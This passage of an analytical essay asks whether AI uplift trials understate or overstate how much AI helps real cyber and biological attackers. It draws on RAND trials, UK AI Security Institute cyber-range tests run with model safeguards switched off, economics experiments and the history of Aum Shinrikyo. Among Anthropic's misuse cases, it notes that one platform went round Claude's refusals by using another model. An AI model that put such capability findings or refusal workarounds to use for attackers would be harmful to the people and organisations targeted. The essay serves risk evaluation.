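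An invented example shows why the stage matters. Suppose that 40 of 100 novices get through the opening questions without AI, and that half of those finish the chain, so 20 succeed. An 18-point gain could then arise in two ways:

- AI gets 76 people through the opening, and half of them finish as before, so 38 succeed.
- AI makes no difference to the opening, but 95% of the 40 who get through it now finish, so again 38 succeed.

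If a group of attackers could all get through the opening unaided but otherwise resembled the novices, half of them would succeed without AI. AI would add nothing to their success rate if it helped only with the opening, and 45 points if it helped only with the later questions. The trial's figure of 18 points would be far too high in the first case and far too low in the second. RAND's finding about the early questions makes the first case more likely.

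But the finding is compatible with AI helping in the later stages. In the first case, AI brings 36 additional people past the opening, and they are probably less able or less patient than the 40 who would have managed alone. If half of them also finish, AI may well have helped them with the later questions too. Comparing success rates at each stage hides this help because different kinds of people reach the later stages in the two arms.

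The result can also be read in different ways because it mixes skill and motivation. A determined attacker is already motivated, so any uplift that came from encouragement should disappear. The effect of help with basic skills is less clear. Someone willing to spend several weeks on an introductory course could presumably learn them without AI, in which case AI saves those weeks, but someone who has just thought of attacking a company and knows nothing about networks may never learn them without help.

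Aguirre and colleagues did not separate the effects of skill and motivation. A later trial could do so by teaching the basics to half of each arm before the start and independently offering half of each arm a large reward for every correct answer. If AI's early advantage disappeared among people who had taken the course, skill would be the likelier explanation, whereas motivation would be likelier if it disappeared among people offered the reward. The second result would be stronger evidence against treating the measured uplift as a lower bound.

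RAND recommends that AI companies avoid enabling people who would not otherwise have become attackers, and that security teams prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI. If AI does make people more persistent, then the persistence that distinguishes attackers from volunteers is partly an effect of AI. Someone who would have given up on the first evening then becomes one of the determined attackers that readers want to apply the trial's results to, and the early gain is real for that person.

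### Refusals, the time limit and chatbots

Several features of the trial, including refusals by the model, probably reduced the measured uplift. The model refused at least one query from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants, about a fifth of the AI arm, spent part of the session on three or more follow-ups. Refusals can only lower results in the AI arm, so an attacker who has a model without safeguards should gain more than an otherwise identical participant did. Attackers who use the public product will face the same refusals, but they have more time to rephrase their questions.

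Participants in both arms had eight hours. If AI makes novices 2.2 times as fast, eight hours with AI equal nearly 18 without it, so control participants might have caught up on the easiest chain if they had been allowed to return for two more days. Almost nobody completed the harder chains even with AI, so the gain of roughly zero on these chains is another floor effect. Either they require much more than 18 hours of a novice's unaided work or they require knowledge that neither the novices nor the chatbots had.

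The most important factor may have been that participants used chatbots rather than agents, which are AI systems that run commands themselves, read the results and try again. Participants had to understand each of the chatbot's suggestions, carry it out and report back, and they might misread a suggestion or give up.

### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, four weeks after the trial appeared, RAND published a second study of the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting its models work directly on a computer. It ran the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful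 knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

Technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity, almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours with a chatbot. A few months later, someone with no expertise could have solved them by installing a program and asking it to.

This comparison was not randomised, and several things changed at once. The models were newer, they had tools, and they acted on the target directly instead of through a novice. Any of these changes might explain most of the improvement. Better tools alone can raise a model's success rate many times over, as the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo showed. To separate the causes, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give the 2026 models to novices as chatbots. One model's time and cost were also lower than they would have been from a fresh start, because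 it built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

Even so, a result like this strongly supports the success claim, because when an agent does all the work, its success rate hardly depends on who typed the request. People can still do worse by interfering or by failing to install the program. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical users may find installation daunting, but they expect this barrier to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

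If an agent always succeeds, a person's uplift is 100% minus their success rate without AI. Uplift is therefore largest for people who would always have failed and close to zero for experts who would almost always have succeeded.

This can make the volunteers' uplift an upper bound on attackers' uplift instead of a lower bound. Suppose researchers repeated the trial with agents, and completion of a hard chain rose from 0% in the control arm to 100% in the AI arm. No group of attackers could gain more than that. As AI gets better at doing a task alone, a trial with novices becomes a better guide to how often attackers will succeed, but its uplift figure becomes more likely to be too high for attackers who are already capable.

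### The Zero Energy test

The practice systems in RAND's study were vulnerable by design. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested agents on a much harder target. Its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts an attack from beginning to end. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's earlier range, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company. The institute reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

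The new range, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, the institute reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and had expected it to last a lot longer. Constantin gives these results:

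| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network. That is still a high minimum for anyone who has the model under the same conditions.

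Few people have the kind of access tested, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it says the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An attacker without that head start might do worse than the model did in the test. RAND's follow-up is the better guide to what ordinary access provides, since it used public models, but its targets were easier.

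The institute did not ask people to attack Zero Energy without AI, so the test does not measure uplift. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures cannot replace a control arm, because they show only the difference between two models. A criminal with few technical skills would presumably never get into such a network without AI, so the uplift would be close to the model's full success rate. A team of professionals might get in without AI after weeks of work, in which case AI would raise their success rate by less. But at a median cost of $168 per attempt, they could attack many more networks, since $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts. Uplift per attempt does not capture that increase, which is closer to what British officials have reported about real attacks. AI has added speed, scale and persistence to those attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

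### Tasks that agents do not finish

Skill matters more when an agent succeeds only some of the time. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyber operations, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite.

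Suppose a novice who would never solve a task alone hands it to an agent that succeeds 39% of the time. The novice gains 39 percentage points. An expert who would succeed 10% of the time alone might notice and correct the agent's mistakes and reach 60%, a gain of 50 points. In this case, the novice's uplift is a lower bound on the expert's. On an Elite challenge, a novice who relies on the agent gains nothing, but an expert might still save work by giving it the parts it can do.

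Competitions provide some evidence of this pattern. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results that the training company Hack The Box published in March. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. Experienced groups were considerably more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. RAND found the opposite on its easiest chain.

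The two results may both be right. Technical participants had little to gain from AI on an easy chain that many of them could complete without it, whereas a long contest includes problems that even strong teams get stuck on. Strong teams may also be better at setting up an agent and checking its work. But Hack The Box appears not to have assigned AI at random, so the experienced teams that used it may have been unusually good to begin with. It also sells cybersecurity training, so it has an interest in concluding that human skill still matters. RAND's randomised comparison is the stronger design despite its imprecise estimates, but it can't show how novices and experts compare when both have agents.

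### Targets that do not fight back

An agent's success in a test is a lower bound only for targets like those in the test. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its test ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. If an attack on a real company takes 50 actions, and each has a 2% chance of being noticed and stopped, the attack succeeds only 36% of the time, even if the agent makes no technical mistakes.

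Defenders also change how much the agent helps experts compared with novices. An expert who worked more quietly than the agent, with a 1% chance of detection at each action, would get through 61% of the time. Handing the work to the agent, which gets through 36% of the time, would make this expert less successful. The expert could decline to use the agent, or use it only for work that nobody can observe, such as studying a copy of the target's software. A novice doesn't have these options, and a 36% chance of success may still be a very large improvement for them.

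Defenders' use of AI also has an unclear effect on attackers' uplift. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders. Suppose a group's attacks succeed 70% of the time without AI and 75% with it, and better defences cut those rates to 20% and 50%. Attacks would succeed less often, but the group's uplift would rise from 5 percentage points to 30 because it would depend on AI to keep up with the defences.

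Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include people who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests cost much more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, so a success rate measured against one security team would not be a lower bound on the success rate against a better team.

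## Experiments in schools and workplaces on effort, time and access to other help

Few uplift trials have varied how hard participants try or what help they can use besides AI. Economists have studied both for decades in schools, job training and anti-poverty programmes. Some participants in those experiments had a stronger reason to succeed than others, and many could get similar help elsewhere. Attackers differ from trial volunteers in much the same ways.

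### Paying people to try harder

A school test that doesn't count towards grades is a little like a session in an uplift trial, because people who do badly lose nothing. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) asked whether American teenagers do poorly on international tests partly because they don't try hard. They gave students in the United States and Shanghai 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, the researchers gave some of the American students $25 in cash and told them they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Some students in Shanghai got the same deal in local currency. The students didn't know about the money beforehand, so it could change how hard they tried but not how much they had studied.

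The 2017 working paper covers 727 students in two American and three Shanghai schools, and the published version adds a fourth Shanghai school. In the working paper, the money raised American scores by about 1.5 questions out of 25, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. Shanghai scores rose by about a quarter of a question, which could easily be chance. The Shanghai students were probably already doing their best. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same extra effort on the real test would have moved the United States from 36th to about 19th in the 2012 mathematics rankings.

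Much of the American gain came from students continuing to answer questions late in the test, where unpaid students left many blank. Paying students raised the share of second-half questions they attempted by about 10 percentage points, and they also answered a larger share of their attempted questions correctly.

If volunteers in an uplift trial give up in the same way, a prize would probably raise results more in the control arm than in the AI arm, because a chatbot answers late questions as well as early ones. Suppose 40% of unpaid volunteers succeed without AI and 60% with it, and a large prize would raise those figures to 50% and 62%. The gain from AI would then fall from 20 percentage points to 12.

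American students with predicted scores far below the national average attempted more questions when paid, but their scores barely changed. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that these students did not understand the material. For people in that position, low motivation does little to inflate measured uplift, because trying harder without AI would not have helped them. AI might make their effort useful by explaining what they had missed, in which case the most determined would gain most.

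Whether low motivation inflates an uplift figure therefore depends on how close participants are to managing without AI. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues answered only about 5% of questions correctly without AI, so they probably resembled the weakest American students, and a prize might not have raised their unaided scores much. In the Active Site trial, 78% of the control arm learned to pipette, so on that task participants were more like the students who could do the mathematics if they tried. However, Gneezy and colleagues changed effort only within a 25-minute test, so they did not measure how much an attacker who does not understand the material could learn by studying it for months.

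### What the control group can use instead

In trials of social programmes, researchers often can't stop the control group from finding similar help elsewhere. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, studied a trial of classroom training for workers. Some people assigned to the control group found other training, and some assigned to the course dropped out for better alternatives. The trial therefore largely compared one course with other courses, although readers wanted to know whether training was better than no training. They warn that a programme's failure to beat close substitutes is not evidence that this kind of help is useless.

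Uplift trials tend to have the opposite problem, because researchers bar substitutes that an attacker could use. We can see how much this matters from Head Start, a free American preschool programme for poor children. In 2002 a lottery offered places to some applicants and not others. About a third of the control group went to other preschools. Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, split the average effect into two parts:

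average effect = s × (effect compared with another preschool) + (1 − s) × (effect compared with staying at home)

Among children who attended Head Start because of the offer, s is the share who would otherwise have gone to another preschool. Kline and Walters estimate it at 34%. Head Start raised test scores by 0.370 standard deviations compared with staying at home. Compared with another preschool, it lowered them by 0.093, but the standard error was 0.154, so the true effect could well be zero. The average effect is 0.34 × (−0.093) + 0.66 × 0.370, or about 0.21. A trial that barred the control group from other preschools would have reported about 0.37, which is more than families with another preschool nearby should have expected.

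The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose AI adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of people working alone and 4 points for people who can ask a skilled friend for help. A trial that bars participants from asking other people, as Active Site's did, would measure an uplift of 20 points, five times the uplift for attackers who have such a friend. If half of all attackers have one, the average uplift across all attackers is 12 points.

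Allowing every kind of help would not fix this. In their 2015 working paper, Kline and Walters argue that substitution in an experiment is a virtue when it matches what people do in the wider population, and that experiments which artificially restrict the alternatives can mislead. If everyone in the control arm could consult a virologist, the trial would underestimate how much AI helps an attacker who works alone and must keep the project secret.

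Alternatives can also become easier to find with time. Among children who entered the lottery at age three, the share drawn from other preschools rose from 28% in the first year to 72% in the second. The comparison with attackers is loose, because the rise is partly due to more preschools taking four-year-olds than three-year-olds. But an attacker with a year has more chances to find a course or a collaborator than a volunteer with eight hours or eight weeks.

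A programme can work as intended and still add nothing for people who have a good alternative. *Substitution Bias and External Validity*, by Morduch, Ravi and Bauchet, analysed a randomised trial in South India that gave very poor households what they needed to start a new livelihood. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of a lasting effect on income, consumption or assets, because earnings from the new livelihood replaced wages. A very similar programme made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where wage work was less attractive. An AI model could likewise greatly help an isolated amateur but do almost nothing for a group that already employs a specialist.

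A model that only replaces an attacker's existing source of help can still matter to the attacker. When Head Start drew children out of other publicly funded preschools, the government saved money on those preschools. Kline and Walters estimate that Head Start returned $1.10 in benefits per dollar of net public cost ignoring those savings, and $1.84 under their preferred assumption about them. An attacker who uses a model instead of a paid specialist saves the fee and no longer has to trust someone who might go to the police, but a trial that measures only success rates would record no uplift.

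### People who plan around the help they expect

Volunteers usually learn whether they have AI just before the trial begins. Attackers know AI is available while they are still deciding what to study and whom to recruit, so they can plan around it. Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013), in *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores*, measured how much such planning matters for school grants in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

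A lottery chose 100 of 200 government schools to receive about $3 per pupil a year. The schools spent most of it on notebooks, workbooks and stationery, which parents could also buy. In the first year the grant arrived unexpectedly about two months into the school year, after families had done most of their buying. Household spending did not change, and pupils scored 0.08 standard deviations higher in language and 0.09 higher in mathematics than pupils in the other schools. In the second year parents expected the grant and cut their own spending by 76 cents for every dollar the school received. The gain in test scores shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The notebooks were presumably as useful as before, but the grant no longer gave pupils many more of them than they would otherwise have had.

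Das and colleagues found a similar pattern in Zambia, though the funding was not assigned by lottery. Families almost completely offset a well-publicised national grant by spending less themselves, and pupils' progress did not vary with the grant's size. Schools that received money from their districts, which was harder to predict, saw gains of about 0.10 standard deviations.

The surprise grant comes close to measuring the effect of extra materials when everything else stays the same, while the expected grant measures the effect after people adjust. An uplift trial with fixed hours and no outside help is like the surprise grant. Suppose attackers without AI would take a laboratory course and succeed 50% of the time. With AI, they would succeed 60% of the time if they still took the course, but might succeed only 52% of the time if they skipped it because they had AI. A trial that held the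 course fixed would find an uplift of 10 points, but if the attackers skipped the course, AI would raise their success rate by only 2 points.

Attackers would also have saved the time a course takes, and could spend it on another part of the attack. Parents in Andhra Pradesh had many other uses for the money, but a person obsessed with one goal might take the course anyway, so this objection to the lower-bound reading is weakest for the most determined attackers. Das and colleagues also do not claim that the gains faded only because of household spending. They cite evidence from Kenya and India that existing teachers made less effort when their schools gained an extra teacher.

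### Who gains most, and who agrees to take part

Experiments with AI itself have had mixed results on who gains most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that weaker workers gained most from an AI assistant in customer support. Otis and colleagues found that stronger business owners in Kenya gained most, as did stronger students in Google DeepMind's 2026 trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone.

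The difference may lie in what users have to do with the AI's output. A support worker can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, so the assistant's skill substitutes for the worker's. A business owner has to judge which advice suits the business and then act on it. If so, we would expect novices to gain more than skilled people from an agent that does the whole job, and less from a chatbot whose advice is hard to apply. But these results compare people who differ in ability, not determination, so we can't infer from them whether a person who tries harder gains more from AI than an equally able person who doesn't.

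A different problem arises when people refuse to work without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or bar AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a follow-up with newer tools (METR 2026), the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

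METR thinks these later estimates are probably too small. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

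METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. Its argument is better than the usual one for uplift trials because it gives a specific reason to expect larger gains on the missing tasks. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for the tasks developers submit by 4%, but would cut it by 50% for the fifth of their work that they keep back. The true saving is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%.

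This holds only if developers are roughly right about where AI helps, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. TFD also estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most, but the largest of 57 noisy estimates is usually too high.

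Developers may know where AI helps without knowing how much. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, and the median answers were that it had made the work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far such estimates had been from measurements in the past. Attackers and volunteers, if asked, would probably also overestimate how much AI helped them.

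Who volunteers for a trial and how hard they try without AI can make an uplift estimate too high or too low. Heavy users of AI may not volunteer for a trial that could leave them without it, and if they gain most from AI, the trial understates uplift for attackers who use it heavily. But those who do volunteer may not try very hard in the control arm. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Dropping unfinished tasks from a study of speed may remove the slowest unaided work and make AI look less useful. In an uplift trial, unfinished tasks in the control arm count as failures, which makes AI look more useful.

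One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If volunteers increasingly feel this way, control arms will perform worse over time even if people are no less able. We can't tell from METR's evidence whether using AI made the developers less persistent or whether they saw no point in doing slow work for lower pay. In either case, a determined attacker without AI would have kept working.

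### Letting participants show how much they care

Ordinary trials assign AI without measuring how much participants want it. In *Selective trials*, Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg (2012) argue that the results of ordinary trials are hard to apply elsewhere when they depend on effort that researchers can't observe. They propose trials in which participants reveal how much they value a treatment by what they give up for a better chance of receiving it.

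An uplift trial could give each participant $200 and three options:

- keep all the money and have a 25% chance of getting AI
- pay $40 for a 50% chance
- pay $100 for a 75% chance

A random draw then decides who gets AI. Since chance alone determines who gets it among people who paid the same amount, each of these groups is a small randomised trial. If AI added 10 points for people who paid nothing and 25 points for people who paid $100, the keenest participants would have gained most.

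Selective trials can also separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of effort. This is easiest when people can't tell what they have received, as with a pill. Researchers could tell some patients, chosen at random, that they have a high chance of receiving the real drug, and tell the others that they have a low chance. Among patients who received a placebo, any difference between the two groups comes from how they behaved. Among those who received the drug, the difference also reflects how well the drug and the behaviour work together. Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have AI, so researchers need another way to vary their effort.

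Paying for AI is also an imperfect sign of determination. Someone who desperately wants to succeed but expects to manage without AI won't pay for it, and $100 means less to a rich participant than to a poor one. Those who pay most may do so because they correctly expect AI to help them. That would be relevant to attackers, who also choose whether to use AI, but it would not show that trying harder increases the gain from AI.

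### A trial that would test the bound

The best test would change effort and access to help directly, using safe tasks. It could work as follows.

1. Researchers randomly assign AI, a short or long time budget, and a small or large prize for success, each independently of the others.
2. They also randomly allow some participants in both arms to get human help, with a fixed budget for hiring a tutor or specialist. The control arm can then use the kind of help that an attacker might find, and the AI arm can use it too.
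3. They record progress on intermediate steps as well as final success, and follow the participants with long budgets until the control arm stops improving.

If only the control arm were allowed human help, the trial would compare AI with a specialist, but an attacker can use both. Researchers could also tell some participants weeks in advance that they will have AI, to see whether they prepare less.

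The main comparison is between the gain from AI under ordinary trial conditions and the gain from AI when people have a long time, a large prize and human help. The results in the table are invented.

| Conditions | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time, small prize, no human help | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Long time, large prize, human help: bound holds | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
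| Long time, large prize, human help: bound fails | 60% | 68% | 8 points |

The result would support the bound if the gain from AI stayed the same or grew as conditions became more like an attacker's, and would refute it, for that task and model, if the gain clearly shrank. Success with AI rises well above 30% in both of the invented outcomes, so a trial that improved conditions only for the AI arm could not distinguish between them.

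A mixed result is quite likely. The gain from AI might grow with time and prizes but almost disappear when people can hire a specialist. The gain measured in an ordinary trial would then be a lower bound for isolated attackers but not for those who can get expert help.

Stopping too early could produce false support for the bound, since in the effort model the gain can grow before it shrinks. Researchers might do this if success comes suddenly after a long period of learning, because the control arm would seem to have stopped improving while it was still acquiring skills. Progress on the intermediate steps could reveal that learning. If that progress has stopped too, researchers would still need to check that participants haven't just lost interest.

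Even a well-run trial could support the lower bound only within the range it tested. A prize of several thousand dollars might produce more effort than an hourly wage, but no prize can reproduce the motives of someone willing to die for a cause. A clear failure would be stronger evidence, because one well-measured counterexample is enough to show that more effort and better help do not always increase the gain from AI.

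Cost is the biggest obstacle. Detecting a change in the gain from AI when the prize is large takes about four times as many people as detecting a gain of that size. If roughly 30% of people succeed in each group, researchers would need about 1,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference between the gain with small prizes and the gain with large ones. At the Active Site trial's cost per participant, that would cost nearly $15 million, not counting the prizes or the extra months.

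Written and computer tasks would be much cheaper. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does a fixed task. Both designs would make it harder for participants to avoid tasks they don't want to do without AI. For tasks that an AI agent already completes almost every time, researchers hardly need an AI arm and could spend nearly all the money on measuring how often determined people with time and human help succeed without AI.

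## Records of how real attackers work and use AI

The substitution argument assumes that attackers put in a great deal of effort and that AI mostly replaces effort of that kind. Historians and investigators have recorded how some real attackers behaved, and their work bears on both assumptions. The history of biological weapons is the best evidence on the first. For the second, we have to rely on what governments and AI companies choose to publish about misuse.

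### Aum Shinrikyo's six years

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. It is better known for killing 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. Its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody. The report *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with former members, including some on death row, about the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes.

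The cult tried hard, spending six years and about $10 million on biological weapons, according to *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a collection of extracts from a 2014 book by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Its senior members included a physician as well as the virologist who headed the programme. They had a well-equipped laboratory and an extensive scientific library, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports that the cult made ten failed attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. The members also carried on after accidents, and Danzig and colleagues call their persistence impressive.

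More effort would probably have given the cult only more harmless material. According to Bleek in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the most plausible explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous organism. Members produced many tonnes of material, and one of them nearly drowned in a tank of it without falling ill. More effort would probably not have helped the Active Site participants who chose the wrong pieces of DNA either.

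Bleek adds that the head of the programme lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. Danzig made the same point when presenting the study's first edition, saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's chemists did make sarin, and one insider later told Danzig and colleagues that mass production had been only a few years away. The same group, with the same determination, therefore got much further in chemistry than in biology. AI might have given the biologists knowledge that they had failed to acquire in six years, while it might mainly have saved the chemists time.

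Bleek thinks the cult faced several other obstacles, so it would probably have failed even with that knowledge. AI would have had to help with most of those obstacles to make a successful attack likely.

### Effort that does not accumulate

The cult got less practice than its six years of work suggest. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, then started again in 1992 with a different organism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that skill with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a group that switches has to learn much of the work again. In the effort model, attackers spent 1,000 hours on a single task. A group like Aum might put in far more hours in total but fewer on any one task.

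The cult's leader eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. His followers had also been developing chemical weapons, which replaced the biological ones. Someone determined to kill may therefore give up on the task that a trial measures. AI could change that decision. Participants with AI in the Active Site trial got further through the intermediate steps even where they didn't finish more often, and such early progress might persuade a group to continue with biological weapons when it would otherwise have given up.

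Secrecy and fear also made the cult's effort less productive. Its leaders kept the weapons work secret by doing most of it themselves. Danzig and colleagues found that this severely limited the skills available, and they expect other groups to face the same dilemma. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues more generally in *Barriers to bioweapons* that hiding a programme restricts how knowledge spreads within it. She adds that Aum punished failure harshly, so staff reported false results to please their superiors.

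Trial volunteers can admit that an experiment has failed without fearing for their lives. They also have a legal laboratory and staff to maintain it. Attackers with AI could therefore succeed less often than volunteers with AI, even if the attackers are better educated and care far more about the result. The success claim would then fail as well as the uplift claim.

AI might relieve some of these problems, since a model can stand in for outside specialists and its answers wouldn't be shaped by fear of the leader. But the biologists would still have had to tell the leader that their product didn't work, and the group would have had to trust the company running the model not to read the group's questions.

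### What state programmes needed

Government weapons programmes were also slow, even though they had more money than Aum and less reason to worry about the police. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new laboratory with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn the work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. The Americans, who had no one to teach them when they started, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

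The 15-year difference is a poor measure of how much a teacher helps, because the two groups worked in different periods and may have had different standards for knowing enough. But it does suggest that expert instruction complements people's own effort by making it much more productive. If AI could give that kind of instruction, a group that worked for years would gain more from it than volunteers who leave after eight weeks.

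Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that machines can do this, because much of the knowledge passes between people who work side by side. Her book came out long before current AI, and even sympathetic readers have wondered how long its argument will last. In the introduction to a set of reviews in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) ask whether the argument holds for gene editing and which tasks with the new tools still require tacit skill. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* recommends the book but disagrees with its optimism that the barriers will survive progress in biotechnology. For laboratory work in 2025, the Active Site results fit her view, at least for novices.

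Historical cases also give some idea of how often attackers succeed without AI. Iraq worked on biological weapons for twenty years and produced ineffective bombs. Al-Qaida's attempts with anthrax also failed, despite rumoured help from foreign scientists, according to *Anthrax revisited*. These failures support treating trial results as a lower bound for whole weapons, though not necessarily for the single steps that trials measure. The Soviet programme also fell short of its ambitions, but it still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria.

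Aum's ten failed attacks are weaker evidence than ten failures by different groups would be, because one mistake, using the wrong organism, may have caused them all. Another attacker succeeded with the anthrax letters of 2001. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, investigators attributed the letters to an American weapons researcher who had taken a sample from the laboratory where he worked. AI could have added almost nothing to the chances of someone with that training and access.

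Experts may overestimate how often others would succeed. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists from both countries whether terrorists could make such a weapon, they first said it was easy. They changed their minds after she asked them to go through the stages one at a time. Anyone who relied on their first answer would think attackers had little to gain from AI.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

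Unlike historians of Aum, AI companies can observe what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the company's investigations, including five cases of scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. The scientists worked on viruses, venoms and toxins, in research that might equally lead to vaccines or painkillers. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

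None of the five cases involved a novice. In one, a customer who got access through a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. A scientist qualified to do the research could presumably have written an application in a few weeks, so the clearest gain is the time saved. Claude's hypothesis may also have been better than what the scientist would have come up with, but we can't find out.

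Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical. But the company's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest class of models, so the case shows only how much those models help an expert.

The venom case is harder to classify. A researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom molecules and then to develop software that could optimise them. Anthropic doesn't report whether the researcher or a colleague could have written this software without AI, so it's unclear whether Claude supplied a missing skill or saved them time.

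These users went to some trouble to reach Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in their countries. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind one platform that served dozens of life scientists, the operator regained access within days. People who make this effort clearly value AI, as do participants who pay for a better chance of receiving it in a selective trial. But they may value it because it saves time, so their effort doesn't show that AI makes their research more likely to succeed. The same platform used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse, so losing Claude alone may have made little difference to its users.

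Nobody knows whether any of these projects would have failed without AI, or whether any have succeeded with it. Anthropic does not present them as evidence that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the cases show that trials with novices are a poor guide to how much AI helps some of the people Anthropic worries about most. The biologists with doctorates in Anthropic's own virus-protocol trial resemble those people more closely, although they had 16 hours and no laboratory of their own.

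### Cyberattacks that are faster but not new

Cyberattacks are common enough for officials to notice trends. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their networks, said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin reports that the agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. AI had made attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thought the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

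We would expect this pattern if AI replaces labour. A patient enough attacker could have found the same weaknesses by hand, so AI would only slightly raise that attacker's chance of breaking into a given network.

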